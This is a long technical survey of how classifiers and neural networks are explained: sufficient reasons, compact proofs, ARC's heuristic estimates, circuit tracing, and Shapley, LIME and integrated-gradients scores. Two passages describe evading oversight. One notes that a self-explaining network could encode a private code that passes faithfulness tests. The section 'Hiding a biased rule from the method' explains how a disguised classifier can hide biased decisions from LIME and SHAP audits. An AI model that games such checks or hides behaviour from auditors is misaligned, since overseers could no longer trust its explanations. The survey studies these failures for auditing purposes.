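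For classifiers with a fixed number of yes/no features, the theorem gives little information. A tree can test all *n* features, so every such classifier belongs to the third case with a depth of at most *n*. For parity, no smaller depth limit works. Knowing that a constant limit on depth exists doesn't show whether it is 5 or 500. Bressan and colleagues also leave aside how to find the trees.

### Networks that output their own reasons

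A network can also learn to give a reason along with each label. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks this way because finding a smallest reason after training is hard. They prove that even finding an exact reason within a factor of roughly √*n* of the smallest size is intractable in the worst case.

Their networks have a second output that gives every feature a number between 0 and 1. The features with at least 0.5 form the reason. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

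prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. To compute the faithfulness loss, the training program keeps the features in the reason, changes the others, and reruns the network on the altered input. This loss is high if the network no longer gives its original label. The size loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output, so minimizing it pushes them towards zero. Raising ξ gives shorter reasons that fail more often.

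For images, the program searches for the most damaging change to the other pixels, keeping each pixel within 0.12 of its original brightness. For text, it replaces the other words with a blank marker.

| Task | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that passed the test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
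| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Sentence pairs | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |

The model produces its reasons almost instantly, whereas the older methods in the comparison took about two to four minutes per large photograph. Training takes at least twice as long as usual. The results are best on digits, where an average reason has about 11 pixels. On large photographs, nearly one reason in five fails the test. Anchors, the 2018 method, passed the same test more often (89%), with reasons that covered about a fifth of the image. For text, the reasons grew to about half the input when random words, rather than blanks, replaced the missing words.

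A reason can pass the test without being sufficient, because the test may miss a change that would alter the label. For images, the test covers only small changes in brightness, as VeriX's guarantee does. Training on deliberately altered images also tends to make a network harder to fool, so some reasons may pass because the label would have stayed the same even with no pixels fixed.

Bassan and colleagues also trained a digit network with the pixels outside each reason replaced by random values. Its reasons averaged about five pixels and passed the test 99% of the time. But because the same network chooses the pixels and then classifies the image from them, it could learn a private code in which certain pixels stand for certain digits. The three losses would not penalize this, and the reasons would still be short and pass the test.

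## Looking for a short account of how a trained network works

Often the network cannot be replaced, so its behaviour has to be explained. A sufficient reason explains only one decision, and only in terms of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a network's weights compute, and try to describe the steps between input and output. Such a description may be only a sentence long, but it can be hard to tell whether it is true and how much of the network's behaviour it covers.

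One way to test an account of how a classifier works is to see what someone can prove with it. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the loan classifier approves everyone with a steady income and no past defaults. An auditor who doesn't know how the classifier works has to run it on all eight applicants who fit that description. An auditor who knows that it adds up points, never subtracts any and approves at 5 or more only has to add the points for those two features, 3 + 2. With 100 features instead of five, the first auditor would have to check 2⁹⁸ applicants, while the second would still need only one sum.

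### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, a component that determines how much each input number counts. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

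The weights show how the network picks the largest of four numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever it attends to into its answer. Even if the other three numbers are all one smaller than the largest, the largest gets more than half the attention.

Gross and colleagues scored this account by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Each proof consists of a general argument that a calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one network. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

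| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the weights | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | how the network divides into parts | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | the whole account of attention and copying | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof checks only simple inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network is right on [10, 63, 20, 5] if it is right on [10, 63, 10, 5], [20, 63, 20, 5] and the other simple inputs made from the same numbers. The guarantee drops to 95.3% because the proof counts an input as an error if the network fails on any of the simple inputs made from its numbers.

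The sub-cubic proof saves more work by assuming the worst about parts of the network that the account treats as unimportant. Finding the worst case for each part separately can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of *y* and −*y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets −10, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the average effect of a shared number into one of the parts. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed 35% instead of 70%.

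The guarantee also depends on how faithful the account is. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for those of the 151 networks where this was closer to the truth.

Attempts to shorten the proofs further failed because the worst-case allowances for small errors added up. The network computes attention by multiplying several matrices, each close to a very simple matrix plus small leftovers with no visible pattern. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the leftovers combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the leftovers have little effect, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that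 work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

If they are right, an account can be correct about everything important and still give a poor guarantee. The proofs are also impractical to read, since even the sub-cubic one takes about 250 operations per weight in the network. A person would instead read the sentence about attention and copying, and use the proof to test how much of the network's accuracy that sentence explains.

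### Larger networks and competing explanations

Compact proofs can help settle disputes between rival explanations of a network. Researchers had published two incompatible explanations of networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered a third, then converted all three into proofs about the networks' accuracy. The new explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four ways of explaining networks against criteria from the philosophy of science. They judged compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of the criteria into account. They also pointed out that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

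All these proofs depended on someone working out by hand how a particular network does a particular task. Another such task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Earlier explanations of networks that do this treated the ordinary layers of neurons, called MLP layers, as a black box, or described them only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains these layers as a form of numerical integration.

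*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to produce proofs automatically. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model at once, using a few active features from a long list. The proof then goes through the model layer by layer and limits how far the crosscoder's description can be from the real activity. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

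*K*ε + (new error added by this layer),

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer had *K* = 3, an error in the first could grow 59,049-fold over the next ten. For current crosscoders the bounds on a whole model are vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing, though the bounds for a single MLP layer are not.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, and the description stayed almost as accurate. This reduces the errors, but not enough for a useful proof about the whole model.

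### Best guesses instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks proofs about large networks will never be practical. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways nobody has reason to expect. ARC wants to use heuristic arguments, which are best guesses made by assuming that the parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, someone who knows of no pattern in the digits of π can guess that a tenth of them are 0. The guess may have to change if a pattern turns up.

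ARC tried this on the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Its argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

A best guess can be very short and wrong, so length alone is not a fair score. ARC adds the arbitrary choices in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the behaviour for someone who knows the explanation, measuring both in bits. Its example is a random-looking circuit of logic gates that has eight true/false inputs but outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

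| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an "or", which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the "not" gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every "and" in one half is an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because it makes one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other, so one of the two must always be true. The third barely improves on the second by itself, but it is a step towards the fourth. By this measure, a table of memorised facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised them, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

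### What it costs to find an explanation

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. For example, if a model predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera, the explanation should show whether that prediction is based on a person being there or on someone tampering with the camera.

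An explanation can be larger than the system it explains, with no limit on how much larger. Christiano gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but a regularity on the grid might exist only because of one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. He therefore rejects the simplest reason to believe the conjecture, which is that explanations are always smaller than models. If they were, an explanation of a network with 175 billion parameters would need at most 175 billion numbers, and a computer could search for it while training the network.

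Christiano argues that the search can still be feasible. Gliders, which are small moving patterns, can link events in distant parts of the grid. They cause a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to form often by chance. A search that tries as many random cells as the grid contains should therefore find gliders too. He calls the conjecture plausible and says he knows of no clear counterexample, but that he has no strong argument for it in the worst case.

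ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a more exact version. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC wants an estimator that uses the weights and an explanation, and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. The explanation can be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights, and finding it can take at most a constant times as long as training. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires it to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

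The estimator also can't extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose its estimate of the average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator has to count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, until an explanation justifies a different estimate.

ARC expects these explanations to be as long and as unreadable as the networks. They would be short compared with a list of everything a network does, and a computer could use them to estimate how often the network fails, but the refused loan applicant could not read one.

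### How far ARC has got

The best results so far are for networks with random weights, before any training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from each layer to the next, without running the network on any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same accuracy. Its advantage was even larger for rare events, which sampling usually misses.

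Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they contain no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that its method depends on the weights being random, because it leaves out high-order correlations and training can make particular ones important. By 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. A 2026 overview from ARC, whose author speaks for himself rather than for the organisation, says that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", meaning one that requires finding and using learned structure. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

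Even tiny networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple numerical tasks. ARC says the largest one it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not fully succeed.

Another worry is that the structure of a finished network might be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Scrambled weights are a worst case, and none of ARC's results suggest that ordinary training produces them. But if ARC's method turns out to need a record of training, an outside auditor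 with only the finished weights could not use it.

### Objections to ARC's plan

Some of a network's behavior can't be explained from the network alone. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training text, which is a result of American politics. If a method lets us accept such facts without explanation, it might also let us accept "this model behaves well whenever we test it", which is the claim we wanted to investigate. ARC replies that facts about the data and facts about the network need different treatment. It is willing to learn by sampling how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because the world, unlike the network, was not trained to look good to researchers. ARC says the network's computation has to be explained from the weights.

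A search for explanations might also go too deep. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be more elegant, but finding it could take far more work than training the model did. The 2025 version of the conjecture lessens this problem because ARC now judges an explanation by whether it allows estimates as good as those from sampling, so a deeper theory is worth finding only if it improves the estimates. Details that are true by chance don't belong in the explanation, and the estimator can check them by running the network. It is still unknown whether a search can find enough structure within the time limit, and ARC will need trained networks to find out.

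A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview, likes ARC's ideas but doubts that ARC has chosen the right foundations. The commenter sees no more evidence for a universal theory of this kind than for basing physics on cellular automata (systems like the Game of Life), and would prefer a less ambitious project that tests and improves the assumptions behind the estimates.

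### Tracing circuits in language models

Researchers who want a readable account of a large language model usually settle for one prompt at a time. Circuit tracing shows which internal features led to the model's next word. It can show intermediate steps that scores for the input words would miss. The method works roughly like this:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a transcoder. It imitates their outputs using a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once.
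2. Label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
3. Run the model on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph.

In 2025 Anthropic published such graphs, which it calls attribution graphs, for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had used the Texas features to reach its original answer. But the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

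The graphs are readable partly because they leave so much out. The method drops small contributions, and researchers merge related features by hand. The method also reuses the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words. Where the substitute doesn't match the model, the graph includes an error term that accounts for the difference numerically without explaining it. Each graph covers only one prompt, so even a perfect graph would reveal little about how the model handles other prompts.

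Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much the features change when a sentence is reworded. They used transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity in a similar way, on five small language models, including GPT-2. They replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the layer with the worst match, about 8 to 16 of the 20 stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of substitute. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 did. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a rewording they concerned workplace culture.

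This doesn't prove that the features misdescribe the models, because a dictionary synonym can change what a sentence means, and GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between a substitute and the layer it stands for, using a solver to guarantee a limit on the gap for all inputs near a given sentence. The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers.

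They then retrained one sparse autoencoder to keep the gap small. The guaranteed limit fell by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14. So the description became shorter and more faithful, although the solver could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. These checks cover one layer at a time, because current solvers can't handle a whole language model.

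*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to attention, which attribution graphs do not explain. Its method can certify, for example, that the words receiving the most attention stay the same for every input within a set distance of the original. The certificate does not cover inputs further away, just as the pixel explanations hold only for small changes in brightness.

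## Scoring each feature's contribution

Circuit tracing scores features inside a network, while feature attribution, a much more common kind of explanation, scores features of the input. For the refused loan applicant, it might give the lack of a steady income a large negative score and the clean repayment record a small positive one. These scores are easy to read, but their meaning depends on how the method handles a feature when it treats its value as unknown.

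### Shapley values

The best-known scores come from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular tool SHAP on this idea. The team members are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are random. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

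φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In other words, we reveal the applicant's features one at a time in a random order and note how much the average output moves when we reveal feature *i*. The score is the average of that movement over all possible orders.

For the loan classifier, we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and toss a coin for each unknown feature. Then *v*(*S*) is the probability of approval, which is one minus the probability of refusal that we used for δ-sufficient reasons. It starts at 1/2. If we reveal the lack of income first, it falls to 3/16, a change of −5/16. The change can be larger if we already know other features:

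| Features already revealed | Average change when we reveal the lack of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5/16 |
| 1 | −5/16 |
| 2 | −1/3 |
| 3 | −3/8 |
| 4 | −1/2 |

Income is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or last, so its score is the average of these five numbers, −11/30. The same calculation gives +2/15 each for no past defaults and low debt, and −1/5 each for the missing account and home. The five scores add up to −1/2, the total change in the probability of approval from 1/2 to 0. Researchers call this property completeness or efficiency.

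*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists efficiency with three other properties, such as giving zero to uninformative features, and says that only Shapley values have all four. But Shapley values are unique only for a given *v*, and the paper describes two choices. The interventional one draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, as our coin tosses do. The observational one draws them from cases that share the known values. The lender records the applicant's district but gives no points for it, so its interventional score is always zero, but its observational score can be large if the district predicts income.

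Exact scores are also slow to compute, because the number of sets *S* doubles with each added feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) notes that computing them is #P-complete even for simple voting games, so no fast method is likely to exist in general. SHAP therefore estimates the scores from samples.

Lundberg and Lee's original theory also contained a mistake. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives an example with three features in which the scores, as Lundberg and Lee defined them, add up to 1 instead of 2. The paper repairs the proofs.

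### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, imitates the model near one input. It makes many altered copies *x*′ of the input, runs the model *f* on each, and fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the features, by minimising

Σ π(*x*′) [ *f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′) ]² + Ω(*g*).

The factor π(*x*′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes *g* for using many features. Each feature's weight in *g* is its score.

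Suppose we fit *g* to all 32 possible loan applicants, halve the weight π for each answer that differs from the refused applicant's, and leave out the penalty. The lack of income then scores about −0.65, the clean record and the low debt +0.35 each, and the missing account and home −0.21 each. If all 32 applicants had equal weight, each feature's score would be the same size for every applicant, so only π makes the explanation local. LIME sets π by rule of thumb.

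Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input with a baseline *b*, an input meant to represent the absence of every feature. For images the baseline can be a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from *b* to the input *x* and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way:

scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ( *b* + α(*x* − *b*) ) dα.

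These scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). The method needs an output that varies smoothly, so for the lender we explain the points total instead of the decision. We count "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. If the baseline is "no" to everything, the total rises from 0 to 4, and the clean record and low debt each score 2. If the baseline is "yes" to everything, the total falls from 9 to 4. The lack of income then scores −3, and the missing account and missing home each score −1.

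| Feature | Shapley | Fit in the style of LIME | Integrated gradients from all "no" | Integrated gradients from all "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income | −0.37 | −0.65 | 0 | −3 |
| No past defaults | +0.13 | +0.35 | +2 | 0 |
| Low debt | +0.13 | +0.35 | +2 | 0 |
| No long-held account | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0 | −1 |
| No home | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0 | −1 |

Changing the baseline switches the selected features from exactly the three that guarantee the refusal to exactly the two that don't. A feature that matches the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, although some black pixels were necessary in VeriX's exact explanation of a handwritten 2.

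The 2017 paper also claimed that only integrated gradients met certain requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). These results determine the formula but not the choice of baseline.

### How many scores to show

Every feature gets a number, so the full explanation of a 784-pixel image has 784 numbers. In practice, people look only at the largest. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work and typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features.

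A list cut off like this guarantees nothing about the features left out. For the refused applicant, the three features with the largest Shapley scores happen to be in the sufficient reason. But in the LIME-style fit, the three features with the largest scores are income, past defaults and debt, and if we fix only those, the probability of refusal is just 1/4.

Sometimes no score is large. For parity with 100 features, revealing the features one at a time doesn't change the expected output until the last one, so every score has magnitude 1/200. Any top ten would be arbitrary and would account for only a tenth of the total. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, a short list can at least include the sum of the omitted scores. But a small sum doesn't show that the omitted features are unimportant, since large positive and negative scores can cancel.

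### The dispute over irrelevant features

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. The refused applicant has only one such reason, consisting of income, account and home. The clean record and the low debt are therefore irrelevant to this refusal, yet each has a Shapley score of +2/15.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values, that relevant features can have values of zero, and that an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one. They concluded that these scores will mislead people who use them to make decisions.

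The loan example is weak support for this. The positive scores correctly indicate that a clean record and low debt count in an applicant's favour, which is useful to know and which the sufficient reason leaves out. Létoffé and colleagues give a much more troubling example. Their model has two yes/no features and outputs a number:

- If the first feature is "yes", the output is 1.
- If the first is "no" and the second is "yes", the output is 3/2.
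- If both are "no", the output is −1/2.

For an input with two "yes" answers, the first feature guarantees the output of 1, and changing the second alone does nothing. But the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and revealing it afterwards lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

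This can't happen when the output is a label coded as 0 or 1, because revealing a feature that settles the decision always moves the average all the way to the label, so the changes all have the same sign. It can happen when the output is a probability, as rescaling the three outputs to 0.75, 1 and 0 shows. Létoffé and colleagues also built a continuous model with the same problem, so sudden jumps in the output aren't the cause. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to *v*, which averages over inputs that have little to do with the prediction. In the two-feature model, the second feature matters only when the first is "no", which isn't true of this input.

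The usual reply is that scores and relevance measure different things. A Shapley value measures how far learning a feature moves the expected output on average, and nobody promised that it would identify guarantees. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that earlier advocates did make a similar promise, that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0. The paper adds that it would be mystifying if some other meaning kept the scores from misleading people.

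The reply seems right about what the scores measure. In the theorem behind them, a feature has no influence if it never changes *v* for any set, and the applicant's clean record does change it. But the reply doesn't help someone who sees a score of 0 and concludes that the feature made no difference, which is wrong in the two-feature model.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but setting *v*(*S*) to 1 if *S* is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the refused applicant, income, account and home would each score 1/3. These equal scores reflect that all three are needed, but not that income carries three times as many points. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) develops other scores based on minimal sufficient reasons.

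Létoffé and colleagues compared their corrected scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of ranking similarity that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average similarity was below 0.5 on eight of the datasets and 0 on handwritten digits, but it was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, so their report of essentially no correlation is a little too strong. For complicated models, their tool checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample. A fast and exact version is unlikely, because any score that is zero only for irrelevant features would show whether a feature is relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding this is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier.

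### Whether scores predict the effect of a change

People also use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

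Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and has to decide which of two ways the output responds to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting one behaviour, and specificity the probability of correctly detecting the other, each for the least favourable model. Then

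specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin does equally well, with 1/2 for each.

When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose the feature is income, an applicant's chance of approval is 60%, and the average is 50%. The score is then +0.1, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chance. The proof extends this to many features. For any score and any behaviour near the input, it constructs a model that has both by adjusting the model's behaviour far from the input.

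The theorem requires features with nearby values and a family of models rich enough to include these constructions, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores do give the right direction. It is also a worst-case result, so the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores showed which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

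They recommend deciding which question to answer and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and an over 90% chance of catching a real effect. The example assumes that the output can't change faster than the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable from one model to another, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose steady income and low debt nearly always occur together. One accurate model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on debt, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. This matters less when explaining one fixed model, but a lender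 who retrains its model every month could find that the top-ranked feature changes while the decisions stay almost the same.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

For images, people usually view scores as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest scores. A map that highlights the outline of a bird looks convincing even though an edge detector would produce something similar without using any classifier.

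*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a saliency map shows what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares the two networks' maps. If the map stays the same in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned.

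Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With random weights, the signs of its scores became unrelated to the original ones, but the bird was still visible in the map. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the weights are.

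*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. So a method can fail partly because each test image contains only the object that determines its label.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges that weight randomisation has important shortcomings and uses it only as a supplementary check. The test still catches problems. In November 2026, *FedXCrop* applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The table shows how closely the maps matched the originals after randomisation, where 1 means the same ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

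| Parts of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block of layers | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad had been better at locating the diseased spots, but its maps hardly changed after the network lost its ability to classify. Its accuracy may therefore come partly from how the leaves look, since any method that follows contrast would highlight a spot.

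### Hiding a biased rule from the method

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, and these often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. It would train a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones and then deploy

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise,

where *f* is a biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get the biased decisions, while the explanation mostly describes ψ.

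The attack was tested with rules that used only race or only gender. The table shows how often the attack removed that feature from first place in the scores, and how often the disguised classifier still made the biased decision on real cases.

| Data | LIME: bias hidden | LIME: decisions kept | SHAP: bias hidden | SHAP: decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
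| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack worked less well on SHAP. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the attack succeeded in only about 70% of cases, because SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total and tend to spread over several features.

The attack fails if the detector can't recognise altered inputs, so one defence is to make those inputs more realistic. But realistic inputs can bring back the district problem, in which a feature the model ignores gets a high score. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend both methods. An auditor who has the model, not just its answers, could compute an exact sufficient reason, which the attack can't falsify because the guarantee covers every input, real or not.

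### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs matched on fewer than a tenth of the top 11 places in their word rankings. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, showed almost no agreement (0.001).

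They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, apparently in part because it is well known.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that methods with such different results can't all be measuring the same intuitive idea of importance. They compare the scores to statistics such as averages and *p*-values, which summarise something complicated and are useful only when people know what they measure. They think most feature attributions still lack such a clear interpretation.

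*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such scores, similarly argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output, fill in missing features the same way and use the same baseline. Otherwise they compute different quantities and need not agree. For the refused applicant, for example, the Shapley values rank the missing account above the clean record and the LIME-style fit ranks it below, though neither calculation contains an error.

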